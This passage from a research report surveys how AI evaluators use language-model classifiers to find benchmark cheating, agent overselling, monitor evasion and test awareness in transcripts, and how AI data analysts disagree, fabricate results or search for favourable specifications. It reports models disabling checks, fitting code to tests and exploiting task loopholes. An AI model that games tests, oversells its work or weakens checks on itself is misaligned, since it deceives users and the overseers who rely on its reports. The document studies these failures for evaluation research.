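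CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the classifier. Three language models, which CAISI doesn't name, each review the transcript using a rubric written for that benchmark, the original score and information about the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10 for every type of cheating, and CAISI counts a detection if the average is at least 5. The result can differ from a majority vote, since scores of 10, 3 and 3 count as a detection but 6, 6 and 1 do not.

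Staff then checked every successful cheat before reporting it:

| Benchmark | How the models cheated | Share of runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

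CAISI presents these rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable because people removed the false alarms but the classifier may have missed some cases. The numbers are small enough for people to check. The 0.2% on SWE-bench is five solutions in about 2,500 runs, all five by OpenAI's o4-mini. The high rate on CVE-Bench came largely from a few tasks with loopholes that several models found, so it reflects the design of those tasks as well as the models' behaviour.

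CAISI reported that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. But staff confirmed only the successful cases by hand, so the counts of failed attempts depend on the classifier's specificity.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how staff improved the classifier. They started with automated reviewers deliberately set up to flag too much, which might include any internet search, then read the flagged runs and tightened the rubric. The reviewers were often unable to determine from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so staff gave them the score as well. The reviewers also raised many false alarms on hacking puzzles until staff provided the intended solutions.

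Rewriting the agents' instructions also reduced false alarms. The old CVE-Bench instructions told agents to use only the files provided, although CAISI considered it fair to download the target's source code. A reviewer that took the rule literally would have flagged an agent for downloading it. CAISI doesn't publish figures for how much any of these changes helped.

### Inspect Scout and the UK institute's pipeline

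The UK AI Security Institute worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that runs scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. It includes scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and attempts to use tools that aren't available. The last scanner doesn't need a language model, because a text search can find error messages such as "command not found".

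The institute recommends seven stages: define the purpose, organise the transcripts, read some of them, refine the question, design the scanner, validate it and use the results. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff from the institute and CAISI, give detailed advice on each stage. They recommend that a scanner explain its reasoning before giving a label and cite the passages it relied on, because citations make invented evidence easier to catch. The validation sample should cover every label, borderline cases and transcripts the scanner didn't flag. They leave open how many transcripts to validate and how much accuracy falls as transcripts get longer.

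The researchers tested their refusal scanner on 400 transcripts that one of them had labelled. It scored an F1 of 0.998 for whether the agent refused, which is consistent with about one mistake, and chose the correct category out of four 99.0% of the time. However, the researchers name GPT-5 as the scanner model in one sentence and attribute the score to Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model achieved it. They later widened the definition of an indirect refusal and tested the new version on the same validation set. A fresh sample would have been a fairer test, since a rubric usually does better on the cases used to improve it.

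### Labels that change a capability estimate

The institute also uses a language model to look for cheating in its own hacking evaluations. The classifier described in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* labels both whole runs and individual actions. Staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and they estimated how much it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had found. Every model they tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models were tested and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%.

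The institute doesn't name the classifier's underlying model or publish its error rates. It describes the results as lower bounds, but this is true only if the classifier's misses outnumber its remaining false alarms. False alarms are less of a concern for a result of 14% than for one of 1%. The estimate of how much the classifier misses is probably too low, because examples that people have already found are likely to be easier to spot than the rest.

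For the capability scores it publishes, the institute uses the classifier and has staff read transcripts to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the results. Staff also tried asking the models whether they had cheated, but the answers were too inconsistent to replace a classifier.

Decisions about cheating can change a headline result enormously. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated rate, here 50%. METR got three estimates from the same runs:

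| Treatment of runs labelled as cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. All three also assume the cheating labels are correct, so if the labels contain errors, the uncertainty is larger than the intervals show.

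### Transluce's study of real coding sessions

Tests can show what a model does under unusual conditions, but not how often it misbehaves in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research lab Transluce, covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some of the sessions come from a public collection called SWE-chat, and the rest come from Transluce.

The researchers looked for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports, for example by reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's work without the user's permission. They called a case severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live system.

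| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The classifier was Claude Opus 5. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, drafted the rubrics from a description and examples, and the researchers edited them by hand. They tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the severe cases and compared the results with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol make the best case against each severe label and decide whether to keep it. They read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again. Transluce published the rubrics and the data, but not the classifier's sensitivity or specificity.

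### How much of the 1.8% could be false alarms?

In principle, the whole reported rate of 1.8% could be false positives, since a classifier with a specificity of 98.2% would report that rate even if there were no real cases. If the sensitivity is 80%, a specificity of 99% would imply a true rate of 1.0%, and a specificity of 99.9% would imply 2.1%. A small hand-labelled set isn't enough to determine which of these specificities is right.

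The classifier found severe overselling in only 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions (about 4 of 3,627), so its false-positive rate on those sessions can't have been much higher than that. If the false-positive rate was the same on the public sessions, nearly all of the 1.8% flagged there were real cases.

The classifier's error rate may have differed between the two datasets, though. A classifier is more likely to mistake mild overselling for severe overselling than to find a severe case in an honest session, and mild overselling was about six times as common in the public data as in Transluce's own. If the four severe cases in Transluce's data were really mild, the classifier exaggerated the severity of about 2% of the 207 sessions with any overselling. The same rate in the public data would account for about 0.7 of the 1.8 percentage points. With only four cases to estimate it from, the rate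 could be as high as 5%, which would account for nearly all 1.8 points.

A rate of 1.8% represents about 86 public sessions. That is few enough for people to check the rate by reading them all and reporting how many they would confirm, as CAISI did with successful cheats.

That would address false alarms but not missed cases, so the true rate could be higher than 1.8%. The rubric requires strong evidence before the classifier labels a case severe, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed only the cases that Opus 5 had already labelled severe. At least 4,578 of the 4,788 public sessions in the overselling analysis came from Claude models, so the classifier was mostly judging models from its own family. If it was too lenient, GPT-5.6 Sol's review could not have corrected the error. Transluce also found it hard to detect misleading omissions, because this requires checking the entire transcript for something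 the agent should have mentioned.

The mix of users also affects the measured rate. One person's sessions contained 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half the total. Transluce suggests that this user's detailed review rules gave agents more to break, whereas a session with no required checks can't contain the behaviour. A different group of users could therefore produce a very different rate, even with the same agents and a perfect classifier. Transluce also warns against comparing the models, because people used them for different tasks.

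### METR's estimate of time saved

A classifier can also estimate a quantity, such as time saved. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used one to look for a cheaper alternative to controlled trials of AI's effect on productivity. It drew on 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026.

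GPT-4o first summarised the agent's work, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR divided that estimate by the time the staff spent. It estimated the staff's time by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

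To validate GPT-5's estimates, METR compared them with 34 estimates by its staff. The two were typically within a factor of two or three of each other, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation shows that GPT-5 could distinguish long tasks from short ones, but it can't reveal consistent exaggeration, because doubling all of GPT-5's estimates would leave it unchanged. GPT-5 gave the longer estimate in most of the 34 cases. METR found that it tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and that it couldn't detect when a later session undid the work. The staff's estimates are also uncertain, since nobody repeated the tasks without AI.

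METR therefore treats the results as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. Even with a more accurate classifier, the results could still overstate the gain, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise skip. In a sample of eight pieces of work by one staff member, about half would not have been done without AI, and that half made up 47% of the estimated time. GPT-5 might correctly estimate that a tool would take ten hours to build by hand, but someone who built it with AI hasn't saved ten hours if they would never have built it otherwise.

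Epoch AI, a research group, has also used language models to estimate engineering time and calls such estimates noisy. It uses the median of the estimates, sorts the results into broad groups and likewise treats them as an upper bound. METR's method can distinguish no time saving from a tenfold or hundredfold one, but can't show whether a particular person worked three or five times as fast.

### Anthropic's comparison of tests with real use

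A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so evaluators want their tests to look real. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compared ways of measuring how real a test looks. The researchers used Petri, a tool in which one language model creates a test scenario for another, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the transcripts.

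In one method, the judge rated each transcript's realism from 0 to 10. In the other, it was given a test transcript and a real one and had to pick out the test. The researchers repeated this with 25 real coding sessions and called the share of wrong choices the realism win rate. If the judge couldn't tell tests from real sessions, the rate would be 50%. Across 50 tests, the rate averaged 4.6% with the standard version of Petri and 32.8% when the model creating the scenarios had real instructions, tool definitions and code to work from.

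The judge's ratings clustered around a few values, and it sometimes confidently rated a real session as a test. Win rates from the comparisons varied more smoothly, so the researchers found them more useful for making gradual improvements. Part of this smoothness comes from averaging 25 yes-or-no results, which lets the win rate move in steps of 4 percentage points, while a single rating tends to jump between extremes. The smoothness doesn't show that the judge was more accurate when making comparisons.

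A judge's general bias may cancel out when it compares two transcripts, as with pairs of chatbot answers, but only if the transcripts are similar. When both transcripts were real, Sonnet 4.5 tended to label the one with a harmful request as the test. A high-stakes scenario about shutting down a model had a win rate near 0% even with realistic materials, and rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%. Kissane and colleagues caution that the results depend on the real transcripts used for comparison. They had only 25 to 30 of these in each set, and different judges gave different win rates.

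### How much validation each organisation publishes

Kissane and colleagues knew for certain which transcripts were tests, whereas in the other projects people had to supply or confirm the labels.

| Project | Classifier | Human check | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, cheating | Three unnamed models | Staff confirmed every reported success | None |
| Dubois and colleagues, refusals | GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 | One researcher labelled 400 transcripts | F1 of 0.998; 99.0% on four labels |
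| UK AISI, attempted cheating | Unnamed model | Examples of cheating found by people | None |
| Transluce, overselling and monitor evasion | Claude Opus 5 | Spot checks and a small hand-labelled set | None |
| METR, time savings | GPT-5 | 34 human estimates | Usually within a factor of 2 to 3; correlation 0.83 |
| Kissane and colleagues, real or test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not needed | Examples of real sessions rated as tests |

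The highest published accuracy is for refusal, which is one of the easiest behaviours to recognise. Labels that need more interpretation, such as severe overselling, have no published error rates. None of these projects reports how well two people agreed when labelling the same transcripts, so readers can't tell how consistently people can apply the definitions.

CAISI has the least need for an accuracy figure, because it reports only confirmed cases and doesn't claim to have found them all. Transluce reports how often a behaviour occurs, which is a stronger claim, and has published less checking. But its rubrics and data are public, so anyone can label a sample and calculate the missing error rates. Outsiders would need access to the UK institute's transcripts to do the same for its attempted-cheating rates.

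### Models that work on their own evaluations

AI companies also use models, sometimes including the one being tested, to run evaluations and analyse the results. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, the report released with the model, staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure".

Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model (one with goals its developers didn't intend) could influence the systems meant to measure it. The company didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it judged its training methods unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and had found no evidence of any in this model. It also warned that teams under pressure may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and it was monitoring the risk and developing safeguards.

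The weakness in this answer is that some of the evidence for the model's good behaviour comes from evaluations that the model, or others like it, helped to run. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* objects that Anthropic acknowledged this circularity without resolving it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. He quotes Peter Wildeford, who praises Anthropic for disclosing so much but calls for independent evaluators with real authority.

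The objection applies more to some conclusions than to others. Opus 4.6 had reached the thresholds on most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey to decide that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher. None of the 16 people surveyed thought it could do the job fully. A fault in the test code would have had little effect on their answers, though it could have changed the published benchmark scores.

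Ordinary mistakes are also more likely than sabotage. For example, if a model fixes a crash by skipping the failed runs, the score may rise without anyone intending it. People can catch both mistakes and sabotage by reviewing the changes and rerunning the evaluation with code the model didn't write. Anthropic's account doesn't describe any specific check of this kind.

For the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos, review the company's report. Mythos recommended adding a test for whether a model games its training, which no existing evaluation specifically covered. This shows that a model can find a real gap in an evaluation, but the review wasn't independent. Apollo Research found correlated errors among Claude judges, which suggests that Mythos might miss the same things as Opus.

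Independent evaluators face similar pressures. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and had to delegate much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". When their classifier couldn't reliably separate two categories of message, they merged the categories and explained why. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, discloses that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had, so readers know to check the derivation before relying on the result.

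## Experiments that give many AI analysts the same dataset

An evaluator who asks a model to analyse results gets one analysis, but a second run of the same model might drop different rows, choose a different regression and reach a different conclusion. In 2026 several groups measured how often this happens by giving many AI analysts the same data and question.

### Twenty-nine human teams and one question

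Social scientists had already run this kind of experiment with human analysts. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams of researchers the same records of 2,053 footballers and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Since 27 of the 29 estimates were above 1, the teams disagreed more about the size and certainty of the effect than about its direction.

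The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. They argued over whether to adjust for a player's club and league, which may explain why some teams found nothing. The data recorded only the player's club at the time of collection, though many of the red cards dated from earlier in the players' careers. The analysts' prior beliefs, expertise and colleagues' ratings of their methods did not explain the differences in results.

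The question was also ambiguous. It could mean the raw difference in red cards between the two groups, or the difference that remains when comparing players with the same position and build. These are different estimands, so two correct analyses could give different answers.

### Specifications, multiverses and curves

A specification is one complete set of analytic choices: the data, the variables, the model and the way of calculating the error. Each further choice multiplies the number of possible specifications. In the invented cheating evaluation, an analyst relating cheating to task length must decide whether to keep runs that crashed (two options), whether to use task length or its logarithm (two), which other features of the tasks to adjust for (say, three reasonable sets) and how to allow for the ten runs at each task (two). These four choices alone give 24 specifications.

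A multiverse analysis runs all the reasonable alternative analyses of the same data. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method for the choices researchers make when they turn raw data into a dataset. Researchers now also apply it to the choice of model.

A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest above a grid showing the choices behind each one. If all the negative estimates came from analyses that dropped the crashed runs, readers can see that in the grid. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, include only specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not duplicates of one another, and then test the estimates jointly.

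One way to do that is to shuffle the data. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models!*, about 10% of specifications showed a significant effect of birth order on how readily people return favours. The researchers shuffled the birth-order column 500 times to remove any real effect, then compared the resulting specification curves with the original.

### Nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets

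In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) replaced the human teams with language models. Each AI analyst received a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand. It had up to an hour to explore the data, write code and report whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. Fixing the estimand removes one trivial source of disagreement, where one analyst reports an odds ratio and another a difference in risk.

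The first dataset was the red-card data. The second came from METR's 2025 randomised trial of AI help for programmers, which the analysts used to test the hypothesis that AI makes coding tasks take longer. The third was a long-running series of American election surveys, which they used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3 served as analysts, each under five framings. The neutral prompt asked for a rigorous analysis. The sceptical prompt added that the hypothesis was probably false. The supportive prompt added that it was true and that a journal submission depended on the result. The confirmation-seeking prompt described the job as a stress test and told the analyst to search exhaustively for the specification most favourable to the hypothesis, without fabricating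 anything. The fifth, a stronger version of that prompt, told the analyst not to mention this in the report and ended "I DONT CARE HOW".

In pilot runs, some analysts had written confident reports about results they had invented. Others had recalled the published findings on red cards instead of analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit the full transcript of every run, checking among other things that the reported numbers matched the output of the code. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. These are the percentages that failed:

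| Analyst | Sceptical | Neutral | Supportive | Confirmation-seeking | Strongly confirmation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

Even with a neutral prompt, nearly a quarter of the analyses failed. These models date from 2025, and current ones probably fail less often.

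The prompt's framing had a large effect on the conclusions. Analysts given the strongest confirmation-seeking prompt declared the hypothesis supported more often than those given the sceptical prompt, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the METR trial. Removing the runs that failed the audit reduced the differences between framings but did not eliminate them. Most of the shift came from telling the analyst to search, while just telling it what to believe had a modest effect.

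Analysts given the same framing also differed. On the election surveys, estimates from runs that passed the audit ranged from negative to positive. The analysts had adjusted for different numbers of variables, used different regression methods and standard errors, and pooled the survey years in different ways. For the METR trial, the choices that varied most included how to structure the mixed-effects model and how to treat tasks with a recorded time of zero. For red cards, they included whether to use linear or logistic regression and whether the standard errors allowed for repeated observations of the same people. Bertran and colleagues plot these choices beneath the estimates but don't calculate how much of the variation each accounts for.

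### What an audit by another model can miss

The auditor was clearly useful, since it rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs. But Bertran and colleagues don't compare its verdicts with human ones, so its error rates are unknown. The auditor was also the same model as one of the analysts, Sonnet 4.5. Under the neutral prompt, it failed 5% of Sonnet 4.5's runs and between 19% and 29% of the other models'. Sonnet 4.5 may have been the best analyst of the four, or it may have accepted mistakes that it was prone to make itself.

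In just under 1% of runs, the analyst got the direction of the result wrong, for example by declaring the hypothesis supported when the estimate contradicted it. The auditor did not reliably notice this basic error. A few lines of ordinary code fixed the problem by comparing the sign of the estimate with the sign the hypothesis predicted.

Errors of interpretation are harder to catch with code. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), Claude agents reviewed 72 data-analysis projects that graduate students had already reviewed for one another. The agents and the students found largely different problems. The agents were good at spotting faults in the code and data but, according to the summary in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), missed problems of interpretation and context. Models also seem to notice wrong information more easily than missing information. When *How Well Does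 AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted errors in psychology papers, models found the basic ones so easily that the researchers started deleting important text to make the test harder.

An auditor that reads one transcript also cannot see any other runs. If a user runs the analysis 20 times and submits the most favourable result, the auditor may find no flaws in that run.

### 150 agents and six questions about the stock market

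Bertran and colleagues mostly varied the instructions, whereas Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents identical instructions and then tried to make them agree. The agents, 100 running on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6, received about seven billion records of trades and price quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. They had to estimate how much six features of the market changed per year between 2015 and 2024. The design followed a study in which 164 human teams did about 27 person-years of work. The agents' version took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

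Each agent worked in an isolated container because, in trial runs without isolation, some agents had found and copied other agents' results. Analyses by agents that share a folder may therefore not be independent.

The table gives the median estimate for each question in percent per year, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) and the single choice that best explained the variation:

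| Feature | Median | Interquartile range | Most influential choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted gap between buying and selling prices | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithm or raw level | 88% |
| Realised gap | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or number of shares | 95% |
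| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithm or raw level | 21% |
| Effect of trades on price | −10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |

Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6%. Nobody had told the agents which to measure. Both answers can be right, because the fund's share price rose over the decade, so fewer shares could change hands for more money. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, and among agents that made the same choice, the interquartile range was at most 0.25 points.

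A vague estimand explains only part of the disagreement between agents. For three of the six questions, no single choice accounted for more than 21% of the variance, so the disagreement came from several choices together. Autocorrelation, or how well one price movement predicts the next, is a common measure of market efficiency. Agents that used its absolute value found a median rise of 1.6% a year, and those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6%.

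The agents' choice of measure also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while all of the Opus agents used the variance ratio. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 OpenAI Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. An evaluator who used only Codex would have seen near agreement and might have concluded that the question had one clear answer.

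### Peer review and imitation

Gao and Xiao then had two AI reviewers criticise each report, and asked the agents to revise their work. Many agents made substantial changes, and 42% switched to a different measure. Yet the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% on every question. Across all six questions, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it. In the red-card project, teams of human analysts also read one another's criticisms before their final analyses and still disagreed.

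In the last stage, each agent read the five reports with the highest ratings and revised its own again. Variation among agents using the same measure fell by 80% to 99% wherever they converged, but the way agents switched measures suggests that their analyses had not improved. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars changed to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares changed to dollars. If the top reports had contained a good argument for one measure, the switching should have gone mainly one way. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the examples, which seems right.

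The swap also left the agents divided between two measures, so the overall range did not shrink on every question. An evaluator who shows one agent's report to another before asking for a second opinion may get agreement that adds no evidence.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

A user might reveal what result they expect without asking for it. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether this is enough to bias an analysis. They chose four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they gave 20 agents a short paragraph stating one belief and another 20 a paragraph stating the opposite. They told all 160 agents to analyse the data rigorously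 and did not tell any of them to reach a particular conclusion.

Each agent ran on Sonnet 4.6 and went through ten rounds. In each round, it fitted ten specifications, looked at the results and decided what to try next. At the end, it chose one of its 100 specifications to report.

On all four questions, the two groups of agents reported different results that matched their assigned beliefs. Human researchers had already analysed the immigration data, and 42 of their teams had stated a view on the subject beforehand. The gap between the two sides' average estimates was 0.028 among the human teams and 0.020 among the agents, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. That percentage depends partly on how strongly the prompts stated the beliefs, so it isn't a general measure of how closely agents resemble people.

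Miao and colleagues repeated the immigration test after shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship. The two groups still differed by 0.008, so the agents had found patterns in noise that confirmed their beliefs.

In the logs, the two groups' results were almost identical in the first round. The gap grew over the ten rounds as the agents explored different specifications, and grew again when they chose which one to report. In one pair of runs, two agents saw nearly the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence of a harmful effect. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them, which is a reasonable step, but one the other agent had no motive to take.

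This may explain why Bertran and colleagues found that stated beliefs had little effect. Their sceptical and supportive analysts did not have to fit 100 models and pick one, and in Miao and colleagues' study the beliefs made little difference before that search began. However, the datasets, models and wording also differed, and nobody has tested this explanation directly. It suggests that an evaluator who mentions a hunch and then repeatedly asks for further analysis takes a greater risk than one who mentions the same hunch and asks once.

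### Did the reviewers find anything wrong?

Most of the biased analyses passed review. A GPT-5.4 reviewer passed 137 of the 160 (86%), and the pass rates for the opposing sides did not differ significantly. The results above include only those 137. People with PhD-level statistical training also reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and 31 (78%) passed by majority vote. Miao and colleagues infer that the opposing conclusions came mainly from analyses that were sound but selectively explored and reported.

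The evidence that these analyses were sound is weaker than the pass rates suggest. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, but both passed most of them, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is at most about 0.2 based on the published figures. The human reviewers did not agree well with one another either. Some of the 137 analyses probably contain errors that a different reviewer would have considered serious.

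The reviewers also worked from summaries of each analysis that were about as detailed as a published paper. Bertran and colleagues' auditor had the full transcripts, which would show any search for favourable results. Someone who reads only the finished report can't tell whether the agent fitted one model or 100.

To make the search visible, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value. They collected 4,392 specifications from agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral prompts, all of which had passed the AI review. For any reported result, the m-value is

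m = 2 × the smaller of (the share of specifications with a result at or below the reported one, the share at or above it)

An m-value shows how unusual a result is among other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value shows how unusual it would be if the analysis stayed the same and the data varied by chance. One human team reported a negative effect 12.2 standard errors from zero, far beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result's m-value was 0.03, because only about 1.5% of the agents' specifications gave a result that negative.

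Among the human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were random draws from the agents' collection. Miao and colleagues consider this excess in the tails, which was larger among significant results, consistent with substantial selective reporting. The excess could also reflect differences in method, because about a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried.

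### Weak evidence, or a cheap map of the uncertainty?

These studies can support two views. One is that a single AI-made analysis deserves little weight, since another run could have reached the opposite conclusion. The other is that human research has always had this uncertainty, hidden because most teams publish only one way of analysing their data, and that agents now make it easy to see the others.

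The first attitude is too pessimistic as a general rule, though it is right about loose questions and about agents that search for a favourable answer. On the quoted gap between buying and selling prices, Claude and Codex agents both had a median estimate of −6.2% a year, and half of the Claude estimates lay within a range of 0.43 points. Any one of those would have been a reasonable guide to the others. A single analysis doesn't show whether estimates will agree closely, as they did on the price gap, or vary widely, as they did on trading volume. Repeating the analysis can show this, and Gao and Xiao's first-stage runs cost about three dollars each for all six questions.

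The same low cost makes abuse easier. A human team would need days of skilled work to try 100 specifications and report the best one, whereas Miao and colleagues' agents did it in about 15 minutes for $1.68.

In one encouraging test, Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one human team from the red-card project and let them decide whatever it left open. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own, which suggests that the team's unwritten choices had not mattered much.

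Gao and Xiao mapped the possible analyses of ten published management studies. They gave each agent a set task rather than letting many agents explore freely: one listed the possible choices, a second judged which were valid, a third ran the combinations and a fourth checked the code. This cost between $28 and $96 a paper. They then counted how many valid specifications (combinations of choices) gave a statistically significant effect in the published direction. For one paper, all 216 specifications gave a positive effect, but only 30% were individually significant. For another, none of the 180 specifications was significant under the chosen test.

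These percentages depend partly on which model does the analysis. When a model from OpenAI repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on only six of the ten papers. On one paper, the share of specifications that supported the published conclusion rose from 10% to 46%, because the second model never proposed a control that the first had included in every specification. On the paper where no specification had supported the published conclusion, the share rose to 38% after the second model chose a different significance test.

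A high share doesn't make a finding true, either. In another of the ten papers, 91 of 192 specifications supported the conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the event that was meant to have caused it. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) questions the underlying assumption that the options in a multiverse are interchangeable, since some are better justified than others. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that someone who wants a particular answer can also add or omit paths selectively.

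The range of AI results can therefore be too narrow or too wide. It was too narrow in the market study, where all 150 agents fitted a trend line and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams had chosen, perhaps because the instructions hinted at a trend. It will be too wide if the reviewer fails to reject flawed analyses. None of these datasets has an agreed right answer, so measuring how often AI analysts are correct requires a different kind of test.

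The map is most useful for finding the choices that change the answer. For example, trading volume rose in dollars but fell in shares, which explains why the agents disagreed, and the explanation would be the same whether 60 or 140 of them had counted shares. The proportion of agents on each side mostly reflects which models the evaluator happened to use.

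## Tests of AI analysts where the right answer is known

To find out how often AI analysts are right, researchers need data with answers they can check. They have altered familiar datasets, created simulated data with no pattern, planted patterns in real tables, and given models questions that people had already spent months on.

AI analysts make several kinds of mistake on these tests. In a coding error, the program crashes or calculates something the analyst didn't intend. In a statistical error, the program runs correctly but the method doesn't suit the data. In overclaiming, the written conclusion goes further than the results support. An analyst can also go wrong earlier, by failing to notice what is in the data.

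### Plots that contradict expectations

Simon Couch and Sara Altman of Posit, a data-science software company, built bluffbench to test whether a language model reports what a plot shows or what it expected the plot to show. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (2025), they used a well-known dataset in which more powerful cars travel fewer miles per gallon. They secretly replaced each car's horsepower with the highest horsepower in the data minus the car's own, which reversed the trend. They then asked models to plot the two variables and describe the result. The points rose from left to right, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described a falling trend.

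Eleven "mocked" samples alter famous datasets in this way. Another 13 use invented data with names that suggest a pattern the data don't contain. In one, exam scores don't rise with study time, except for a sudden jump among students who study 20 to 25 hours a week. Couch and Altman ran every sample three times.

*LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026) reports that models described 85% to 100% of the plots correctly when the columns had neutral names such as x and y, so an inability to read plots does not explain their errors. Altman and Couch also had a second copy of the model describe the plot without seeing the conversation or using the axis labels. Its descriptions were usually fairly accurate, but the first copy treated them as doubtful or did not use them.

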